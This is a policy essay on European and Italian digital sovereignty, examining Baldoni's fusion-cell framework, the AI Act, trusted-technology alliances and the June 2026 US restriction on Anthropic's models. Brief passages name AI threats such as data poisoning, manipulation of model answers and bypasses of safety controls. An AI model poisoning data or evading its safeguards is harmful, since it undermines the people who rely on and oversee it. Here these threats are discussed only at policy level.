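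Italian students choose STEM subjects about as often as other Europeans, and FBK Magazine, published by a research foundation in Trento, also finds Italy fairly in line with the EU. The larger problem is that too few Italians graduate in any subject. The share of graduates among people aged 25 to 34 had risen to 31.6% by 2024, still far below the EU average, according to Istat's *Capitale umano e sociale* (2026). A campaign to attract students from law to engineering would therefore leave most of the gap in STEM graduates unaddressed.

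Newer STEM data use a different measure. Istat's *Giornata internazionale della alfabetizzazione* (2025) reports 17.7 STEM graduates per thousand residents aged 20 to 29 in 2022, with 21.0 for men and 14.2 for women. This indicator counts degrees obtained in a single year, so it cannot show whether the 6.7% has improved. Istat also defines STEM broadly, including architects and natural scientists as well as the computer scientists and engineers Baldoni has in mind.

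Emigration makes the shortage worse. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 25,000 graduates aged 25 to 34 left Italy in 2024 and just over 4,000 returned, a net loss of almost 21,000. Among people with Italian doctorates who work abroad, 82% said they had found more suitable jobs there and 74% mentioned better pay. Adding university places would not solve that problem and might increase the number of graduates who leave.

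#### Prescriptions and progress

When Baldoni presented the book in May 2024, he recommended investment in dedicated networks, staff training and, above all, awareness of cyber threats, according to the Provincia autonoma di Trento. The 2025 paper adds student grants and publicity campaigns for STEM subjects. Training and grants are specific enough to put in a budget, but "awareness" becomes a policy only when someone decides who must learn what. None of these measures would give Italian engineers working abroad a reason to return.

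Italy has since done most in the areas where Baldoni already thought it strong. Savini and Staglianò report that a decree of September 2024 put the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into Italian law, with ACN as the national authority, and extended security duties to about 50,000 more organisations in 18 sectors. In January 2026 the foreign ministry opened a directorate for cyber policy and technology. The government presented the reform as costing nothing, which suggests that it mostly rearranged existing staff. A national AI law of 2025 did provide some money for industry by allowing a public venture capital fund to invest up to €1 billion in AI, cybersecurity and related technologies.

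Progress on the workforce is slower. Public spending on education was 4.0% of Italy's output in 2024, compared with 4.8% in the EU, according to Istat. University enrolment grew from about 1.7 million to over 2 million in nine years, but online universities account for most of the increase. Their students are 31.7 years old on average and 63% already have jobs. An online degree may well improve their careers, but the increase in enrolment probably adds fewer new specialists than one would expect from its size.

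### AI in the book and the Safe AI cell

In the 2024 book, Baldoni treats artificial intelligence as both an emerging technology and a weapon, and gives it its own fusion cell, called Safe AI. Santaniello names this cell but doesn't describe its work.

The AI risks Baldoni later described in the Cybertrends interview give some idea of what such a team would study. They include the theft of models, the manipulation of the models' answers, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful examples in the material a model learns from. He expects attackers to increasingly target components that developers share, such as software libraries, open-source models and specialised chips. He also says countries are unprepared for AI systems' own errors and for synthetic content that manipulates what people believe.

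A Safe AI cell that covered all this would overlap with the cells for supply chains, disinformation and emerging technologies. Model theft and harmful errors most clearly need a separate team. For example, someone in government has to know whether a hospital's diagnostic system has started to fail, and an expert on ordinary cyberattacks might not notice because nobody has broken in.

### AI as an industry

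By 2026 Baldoni was treating AI mainly as a question of industrial policy. He told the Politecnico di Milano that Europeans too often think of it as a research field. He said a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory modelled on the European centre for particle physics, might be interesting, but that Europe's real problems concern the AI industry.

The market has changed quickly since he and Di Luna listed its leading companies. Their list omitted the American company Anthropic and DeepSeek, which is now among the best-known Chinese developers. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Chinese companies make the strongest models that anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind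 the leading American models.

Europe's position has changed less. Of the four European companies on the 2025 list, only France's Mistral has large general-purpose models as its main business. ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, but Mistral does not compete for first place. Savini and Staglianò cite Draghi's estimate that, since 2017, American developers have produced 70% of the world's foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built.

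Some researchers doubt that Europe should try to catch up. The Oxford Internet Institute argues that focusing only on reproducing today's technology stack means spending money on "yesterday's frontier". It recommends disciplined bets on fields where no country yet has a secure lead, such as quantum technologies, fusion energy and AI for science.

Baldoni agrees that rebuilding the whole stack in Europe would cost too much, but he and the Institute differ over how long Europe can wait. He has a good reason to want capacity now, because a success in quantum computing in 2035 would not help a factory that loses access to its AI supplier in 2027. But a data centre in Italy with American chips running an American model would leave most of the dependence in place. His plan improves continuous access only if some of the models and the companies operating the data centres are also European, or from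 countries Europe can trust.

### Regulating what one does not produce or understand

Baldoni criticizes the EU's AI Act on the grounds that it is extremely hard to regulate what one does not produce or does not understand. He told Cybertrends that the EU tried to do both. He compares the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared, to regulating electricity before anyone understood Maxwell's equations.

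He does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. He would keep the rules on four subjects that he considers well enough understood:

- social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour;
- facial recognition;
- bias in the data used to train models;
- watermarking, which marks text or images as the work of AI.

These exceptions weaken the rule about understanding. A government can ban social scoring without knowing how the scoring software works, because the ban applies to what officials do with it. Watermarking applies to the output of generative models, which Baldoni says nobody fully understands. Regulation seems to depend on whether an inspector can check compliance from outside.

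Regulators apply the same principle to medicines. They approve a drug when trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, and they can withdraw it if later evidence is bad. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still cannot fully explain how it works. Similarly, the US Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, more than a decade before physicists had settled the laws of thermodynamics.

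The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug is a fixed substance that doctors give for particular conditions, so a trial can test roughly what patients will receive. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, its developer may replace it within months, and users find new purposes for it. Tests therefore cover less of what might go wrong. This is a reason to repeat them, to monitor models in use, and perhaps to be modest about what a certificate means, but it does not show that regulation has to wait for a theory.

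The rule about production is weaker still as a general claim. Most countries regulate cars and aircraft they do not make. Baldoni and Di Luna themselves give two examples of the EU imposing conditions on foreign technology: Microsoft's web browser and Apple's app store. The EU's market of 450 million people gives it considerable power over companies that want to sell there.

Baldoni's argument is stronger if he means that producing a technology helps a country regulate it better. A country with its own AI companies has more engineers who can tell a regulator which rules are workable. It also has an alternative if a foreign company refuses to comply. In 2024 Meta withheld an AI model from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Customers with no comparable local product would have had to go without.

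Some of the expertise can come from universities, which Baldoni calls one of the few independent auditors of AI, able to design benchmarks that compare models on performance and ethics. Medicines are tested in a similar way, and if academics can audit a model by testing it, a law can require the tests. But staffing is difficult. In the same interview, Baldoni says that research has been moving from universities to companies for years, and that some American firms now run their own postdoctoral programmes. University auditors would need money, access to the models and salaries high enough to keep at least some of these researchers.

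### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Baldoni and Di Luna predicted in 2025 that the EU's AI Act would be outdated by 2026. They wrote that discussions began in 2019, the law passed only in 2024, and member states then had two more years to incorporate it into national law. They were wrong about the last step, because the Act is a regulation and applies directly in every member state, unlike a directive such as NIS2. But its duties did start in stages, with most due in August 2026, so the delay they complained of was real.

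They contrasted this with the United States, where President Biden signed an executive order on AI within months of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifying to the Senate in 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, as their paper was appearing. A president can issue an executive order quickly because he needs nobody's consent, but his successor can revoke it in a day for the same reason. Companies that plan years ahead may prefer a law that takes longer to pass but lasts. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a European think tank, defends the Act on democratic grounds, as an imperfect but genuine attempt by public authorities to regain control over the industry.

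In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, which the original text had not specifically prohibited.

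The prediction was partly right, because the EU had to change its law before the main duties took effect, and the new ban closed a gap that generative AI had made urgent. But the Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, which suggests poor preparation more than obsolete rules.

Baldoni told Cybertrends that the Omnibus was meant to correct a law that had ignored his two rules. But it mostly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were already in the Commission's first draft in 2021, before ChatGPT. Those duties include checking training data for bias, a requirement he wants to keep. The duties for general-purpose models, which he objects to, had applied since August 2025 and remained in force.

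## How the book was received, and whether Europe should rely on its allies

*Charting Digital Sovereignty* has drawn little published criticism. Santaniello's review, in the Italian academic journal *Rivista di Digital Politics*, seems to be the only one in Italian or English. He writes that most researchers on digital sovereignty study how politicians talk about it or how governments carry out their policies. He considers Baldoni's approach original because Baldoni limits the subject to national security and examines it from the position of someone who has to govern. Santaniello also thinks the comparison of four very different cases shows that the framework works, and he objects to no part of the book.

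That last compliment is too generous, because the comparison shows only that Baldoni can apply his own criteria to different kinds of state. A harder test would be to give the criteria to several assessors who had not seen his verdicts and check whether they agreed.

Other scholars consider a focus on the state a weakness. *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a paper about such models in general, defines digital sovereignty as the ability of organisations, teams and individuals to control their own digital environments. The choice of definition can reverse the assessment of a country. China's Great Firewall increases the government's control over data, which counts in China's favour under Baldoni's first criterion. But it also reduces people's control over what they can read. A security minister can reasonably use the narrower, state-focused definition, as long as nobody takes a high score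 to mean that citizens are better off.

Baldoni presented the book at his old department in March 2024 (Sapienza University of Rome, *Charting digital sovereignty*, 2024). In May he presented it at the Trento economics festival, where he talked with the director of the local employers' association, and in June he spoke at Bologna Business School. The school called the book "a significant innovation" in its announcement (BBS, 2024), but the passage follows Santaniello's review almost word for word, so it is hardly an independent assessment.

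The book also supplied material for a speech at the Cybertech security conference. In *Cyberdefence, Di Corinto al Cybertech 2024*, Di Corinto (2024) went through several threats from the book and credited Baldoni at the end. Di Corinto was then head of communications at ACN, the agency Baldoni had founded. These events show that Italian officials, academics and business people were interested in the book, but not that any government has adopted its fusion cells or scorecard. Scaringella found Baldoni "very clear" on cyber threats, but that notice is about the 2025 Italian book.

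### Trusted technologies

Since 2024 Baldoni has developed international alliances, the last of the book's four elements, into a separate programme he calls trusted technologies. He describes these in *Freedom will be defended in the tech stack* as supply chains anchored in countries that share the rule of law and democratic government.

Baldoni told the Politecnico di Milano that companies built global supply chains to make products as cheaply as possible, so producing everything in one territory raises prices. Quality may suffer too, because a supplier with fewer customers has less money to improve its products. Baldoni thinks even the United States is too small to compete with China in every layer of the technology stack. "No democracy can face this challenge alone", he told the Italian Senate, according to Decode39's *The limits of tech sovereignty in a fragmented world*. He warned the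 senators that a country that seeks autonomy without enough scale may still end up relying on foreign technology it does not control, because its companies need that technology to stay competitive.

The other half of the case is legal. Baldoni calls a technology contestable when its customers can audit it, challenge it and sue the supplier in an independent court. A company in a democracy normally has to accept all this, while a company in an autocracy may answer only to the ruling party. This gives a ministry a reason to prefer an American cloud to a Chinese one even if the two are equally good and both foreign.

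In April 2026 Baldoni published a white paper with Janice deGarmo and Len Khodorkovsky, two former US State Department officials who work at the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy. They summarised it in a Newsweek article, which the Institute announced as *Freedom vs. Control* (2026). They propose "democratic coupling" in three stages. According to the Institute's *Technology Must Advance Freedom*, democracies would first align their standards and policies, then cooperate on research, procurement and investment screening, and finally invest together in critical technologies. Decode39's *Trusted Tech and Democratic Coupling* lists six areas of work, none of which commits a government to keep supplying its allies: protecting research, expanding industry, making supply chains resilient, coordinating policy, governing risk and using public procurement to spread trusted products.

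In *The New AI Doctrine*, a second Newsweek article, Baldoni and Khodorkovsky cite Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains among friendly countries, as evidence that governments are moving toward their position. At its Washington summit, 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI, and the European Union also took part. Baldoni and Khodorkovsky also want to measure trust with a standard that the Krach Institute is developing to assess a product's technical quality and the democratic governance behind it. The Institute has appointed Baldoni to one of its boards, so he is not a neutral judge of the standard.

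Their main precedent is the Clean Network, a 2020 American campaign against Chinese suppliers of 5G equipment. They say 60 countries and more than 200 telecom companies joined, but three years later only ten EU members had restricted high-risk suppliers. The precedent also fits AI badly. Countries that excluded Huawei could buy 5G equipment from two European companies, Nokia and Ericsson, and the Americans were among the customers. In cloud and AI, most of the trusted suppliers are American. The Clean Network shows that democracies can agree to avoid a rival's products, but not whether one democracy would keep supplying another.

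### The case for a European stack

Francesca Bria, an Italian innovation economist, thinks Europe has to build more of the technology stack itself. In *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, an essay for Noema magazine, she describes a choice between permanent technological dependency and democratic digital systems based on climate commitments, labour protections and social diversity. Cecilia Rikap, Cédric Durand and colleagues call for a publicly led stack in their 2024 roadmap *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*.

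On this view, Europe is dependent as long as Americans control its digital infrastructure, even if the Americans are friendly. American companies must obey American law, so any US administration can order them to stop serving Europeans. Only infrastructure outside American jurisdiction removes that power, which audits and shared standards leave intact. Public ownership would also prevent the owner from selling the infrastructure to a foreign buyer or raising prices once customers had no alternative.

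Baldoni accepts part of this diagnosis. He warns that divided democracies may come to rely on a handful of private companies that control connectivity, cloud and AI together, a result he and Khodorkovsky call "private sovereignty". But he disagrees about the remedy. He says a European digital sovereignty detached from the United States would be another strategic mistake.

Public ownership is also risky, because a government that runs the cloud or the main AI model can switch it off or watch who uses it. Its citizens may have more to fear from that than from a distant company. For the infrastructure to be "democratic", as Bria wants, the law must therefore limit the European governments that would own it.

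Many proposals lie between these positions. Balocco (2026), in *Sovranità digitale, la strategia europea*, presents the Centre for European Policy's assessment of the EU's plans for chips, cloud, AI and open source under a headline that calls for more industry without closing the market. Baldoni and some supporters of a European stack could both endorse that aim. They would disagree about what Europe should do when a trusted ally stops supplying it, as happened in June 2026.

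### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced AI models at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it therefore had to disable both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's less powerful models remained available.

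The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported. Customers had been without it for nearly three weeks.

Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality that evening. Italians would have lost access even if it could. None of the reports mentions an exception for allied countries. An Italian hospital and a Chinese arms manufacturer had the same status under the order, although the idea of trusted technology is that a supplier's country should treat them differently.

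The government did not publish the order or explain it. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. It considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order was probably based on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. They had never used one this broadly, and earlier that month the administration had boasted about how few constraints it placed on AI developers. When the restrictions ended, it was unclear what had changed officials' minds, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*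 (2026).

The interruption probably did little practical harm. The models were new, so few organisations can have depended on them completely, and customers could switch to older Claude models or to a competitor. The US government asked Europe for nothing in return, so this was not blackmail. But the service could be interrupted without any hostility towards Europe. Officials had a security concern and acted within hours, and foreign customers lost access whether or not anyone had thought about them.

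### Whether allies will keep supplying

Baldoni's best reply is that Europe should make itself harder to cut off by increasing its weight in trusted supply chains. To do this, he wants it to develop specialised industries that others cannot easily replace, such as ASML's production of chip-making machines. He also argues that without Europe, the United States would find it harder to reduce its dependence on China for critical minerals and to keep its lead in advanced chips. If he is right, the United States has a good reason not to bully Europe.

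This kind of leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, American chip production would suffer over months and years, while a European company can lose access to an AI model in an evening. The threat could still deter an American government that was planning to put pressure on Europe and had time to consider the consequences. It would be much less useful against an order like the one in June, which officials issued quickly and for reasons unrelated to Europe.

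Allies could deal with that case more directly by agreeing on rules for interruptions. The United States might promise a period of notice, for example, or exempt hospitals and public bodies in allied countries unless the danger came from them. Such an agreement would fit naturally within Baldoni's "democratic coupling." As he and Khodorkovsky describe it, however, the Pax Silica statement endorses trusted alliances and resilient supply chains but does not promise continued exports. An American president could also break such a promise in a crisis, though doing so openly would be harder than sending a private letter to one company.

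Baldoni also wants standards to be open and reversible, so that a customer can leave a supplier without rebuilding everything. On 12 June, a company whose software could send the same request to several AI models would have lost some quality but kept working. Adding this ability is cheap compared with building data centres, and any ministry can require it in a contract.

Reversibility depends on having an acceptable alternative, though. According to DW, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so a European customer that moved from one American company to another might have met a second restriction from the same government. The most capable models that customers can download and keep are Chinese. A ministry could run one on its own machines without any risk of being cut off, but by Baldoni's standards it would be relying on an untrusted provider,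 and it could not easily rule out hidden faults in the model. Mistral's models are somewhat less capable but avoid both problems, which is a good reason for Europe to keep at least one competent developer, even if it never leads the market.

### What a foreign court can do

Baldoni told the Politecnico di Milano that a customer of a trusted company must have a judge to turn to. American courts sometimes protect foreigners against the US government. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list that would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, a federal judge suspended the measure in March, and the department agreed in May to take the company off the list. An American company would be very unlikely to win a similar case against the Chinese military in Beijing.

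Xiaomi needed about two months to get its first ruling, whereas Anthropic's models were back in less than three weeks. A foreign customer would also have had a weaker case. Most decisions under the 2018 export control law are exempt from the ordinary procedure for challenging government agencies in American courts. Constitutional claims remain possible, but a European company with no presence in the United States would struggle to bring one. It could sue Anthropic instead, but Anthropic would probably answer that it had obeyed a legal order. Even if the customer won, it would usually receive money rather than the service it had needed.

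Courts are much more useful when a supplier misbehaves than when supply is cut off. If a supplier hides a security flaw, misuses a hospital's records or ignores the terms of an audit, a judge can order it to hand over documents, change its conduct and pay damages. Those powers make a capability more dependable, but they do little to protect continuous access. Baldoni and Di Luna had themselves written that the loss of supply is harder to mitigate than the loss of confidentiality. Contestability is therefore a good reason to prefer American suppliers to Chinese ones, but not to rely on American suppliers alone.

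### Whether Europe can reach sufficient scale

Baldoni puts Europe at roughly 20% of global demand for advanced digital technologies. The effect of a market this small depends on how much of a product's cost is fixed, meaning the supplier pays it once no matter how many customers it has. Training an AI model is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of running a data centre mostly rises with the number of customers, because each one needs more servers and electricity.

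Take two products that each cost 100 per customer when one supplier serves the whole world. For the AI model, 40 of the 100 is fixed, and for basic cloud hosting, 5. A supplier with a fifth of the customers has to charge each of them five times as much for the fixed part:

AI model: 60 + (5 × 40) = 260

Cloud hosting: 95 + (5 × 5) = 120

If democracies together made up 70% of demand, a supplier serving all of them would need to charge about 117 for the model and 102 for the hosting.

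| Product | Whole world | All democracies | Europe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 100 | 117 | 260 |
| Cloud hosting | 100 | 102 | 120 |

Apart from Baldoni's 20%, these numbers are made up, and they exaggerate Europe's disadvantage because no company serves the whole world and European companies can export. Still, they suggest his argument about scale is strong for frontier AI models and chip design, and fairly weak for storing a ministry's records. Paying 20% more for hosting may be reasonable if no foreign government can stop the service. Europe's disadvantage is larger in the hundreds of advanced software services that cloud companies also sell, because these are expensive to develop.

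A complete European stack would be discouragingly expensive. The 2025 EuroStack study, led by Bria, estimated that Europe would need about €300 billion over ten years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested more than that in 2025 alone, mostly in data centres. Europe does not have to match their spending, since it would be building for its own needs. But €300 billion would not bring it level with them in every layer, and supporters of a European stack would do better to say which layers come first.

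Baldoni partly answers that question by making an exception to his own rule. He told the Politecnico di Milano that it is "certainly necessary" to build stacks that are as independent as possible in areas linked to national and European security, but he would keep shared supply chains for civilian use. This brings him much closer to Bria, and their remaining disagreement is about what counts as security.

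Armies and intelligence services clearly need an independent stack, but they make up a small market, and a stack built only for them would be expensive and would probably fall behind. Hospitals, power grids and water companies are civilian, yet a long interruption to their services could kill people. Italy already treats many of them as a security matter under its version of the NIS2 directive. If even a small share of them needed an independent fallback for their most important systems, European suppliers would have many more customers. Baldoni does not say whether he would include them. Doing so would make the independent stack something close to what Bria wants, rather than a small military project.
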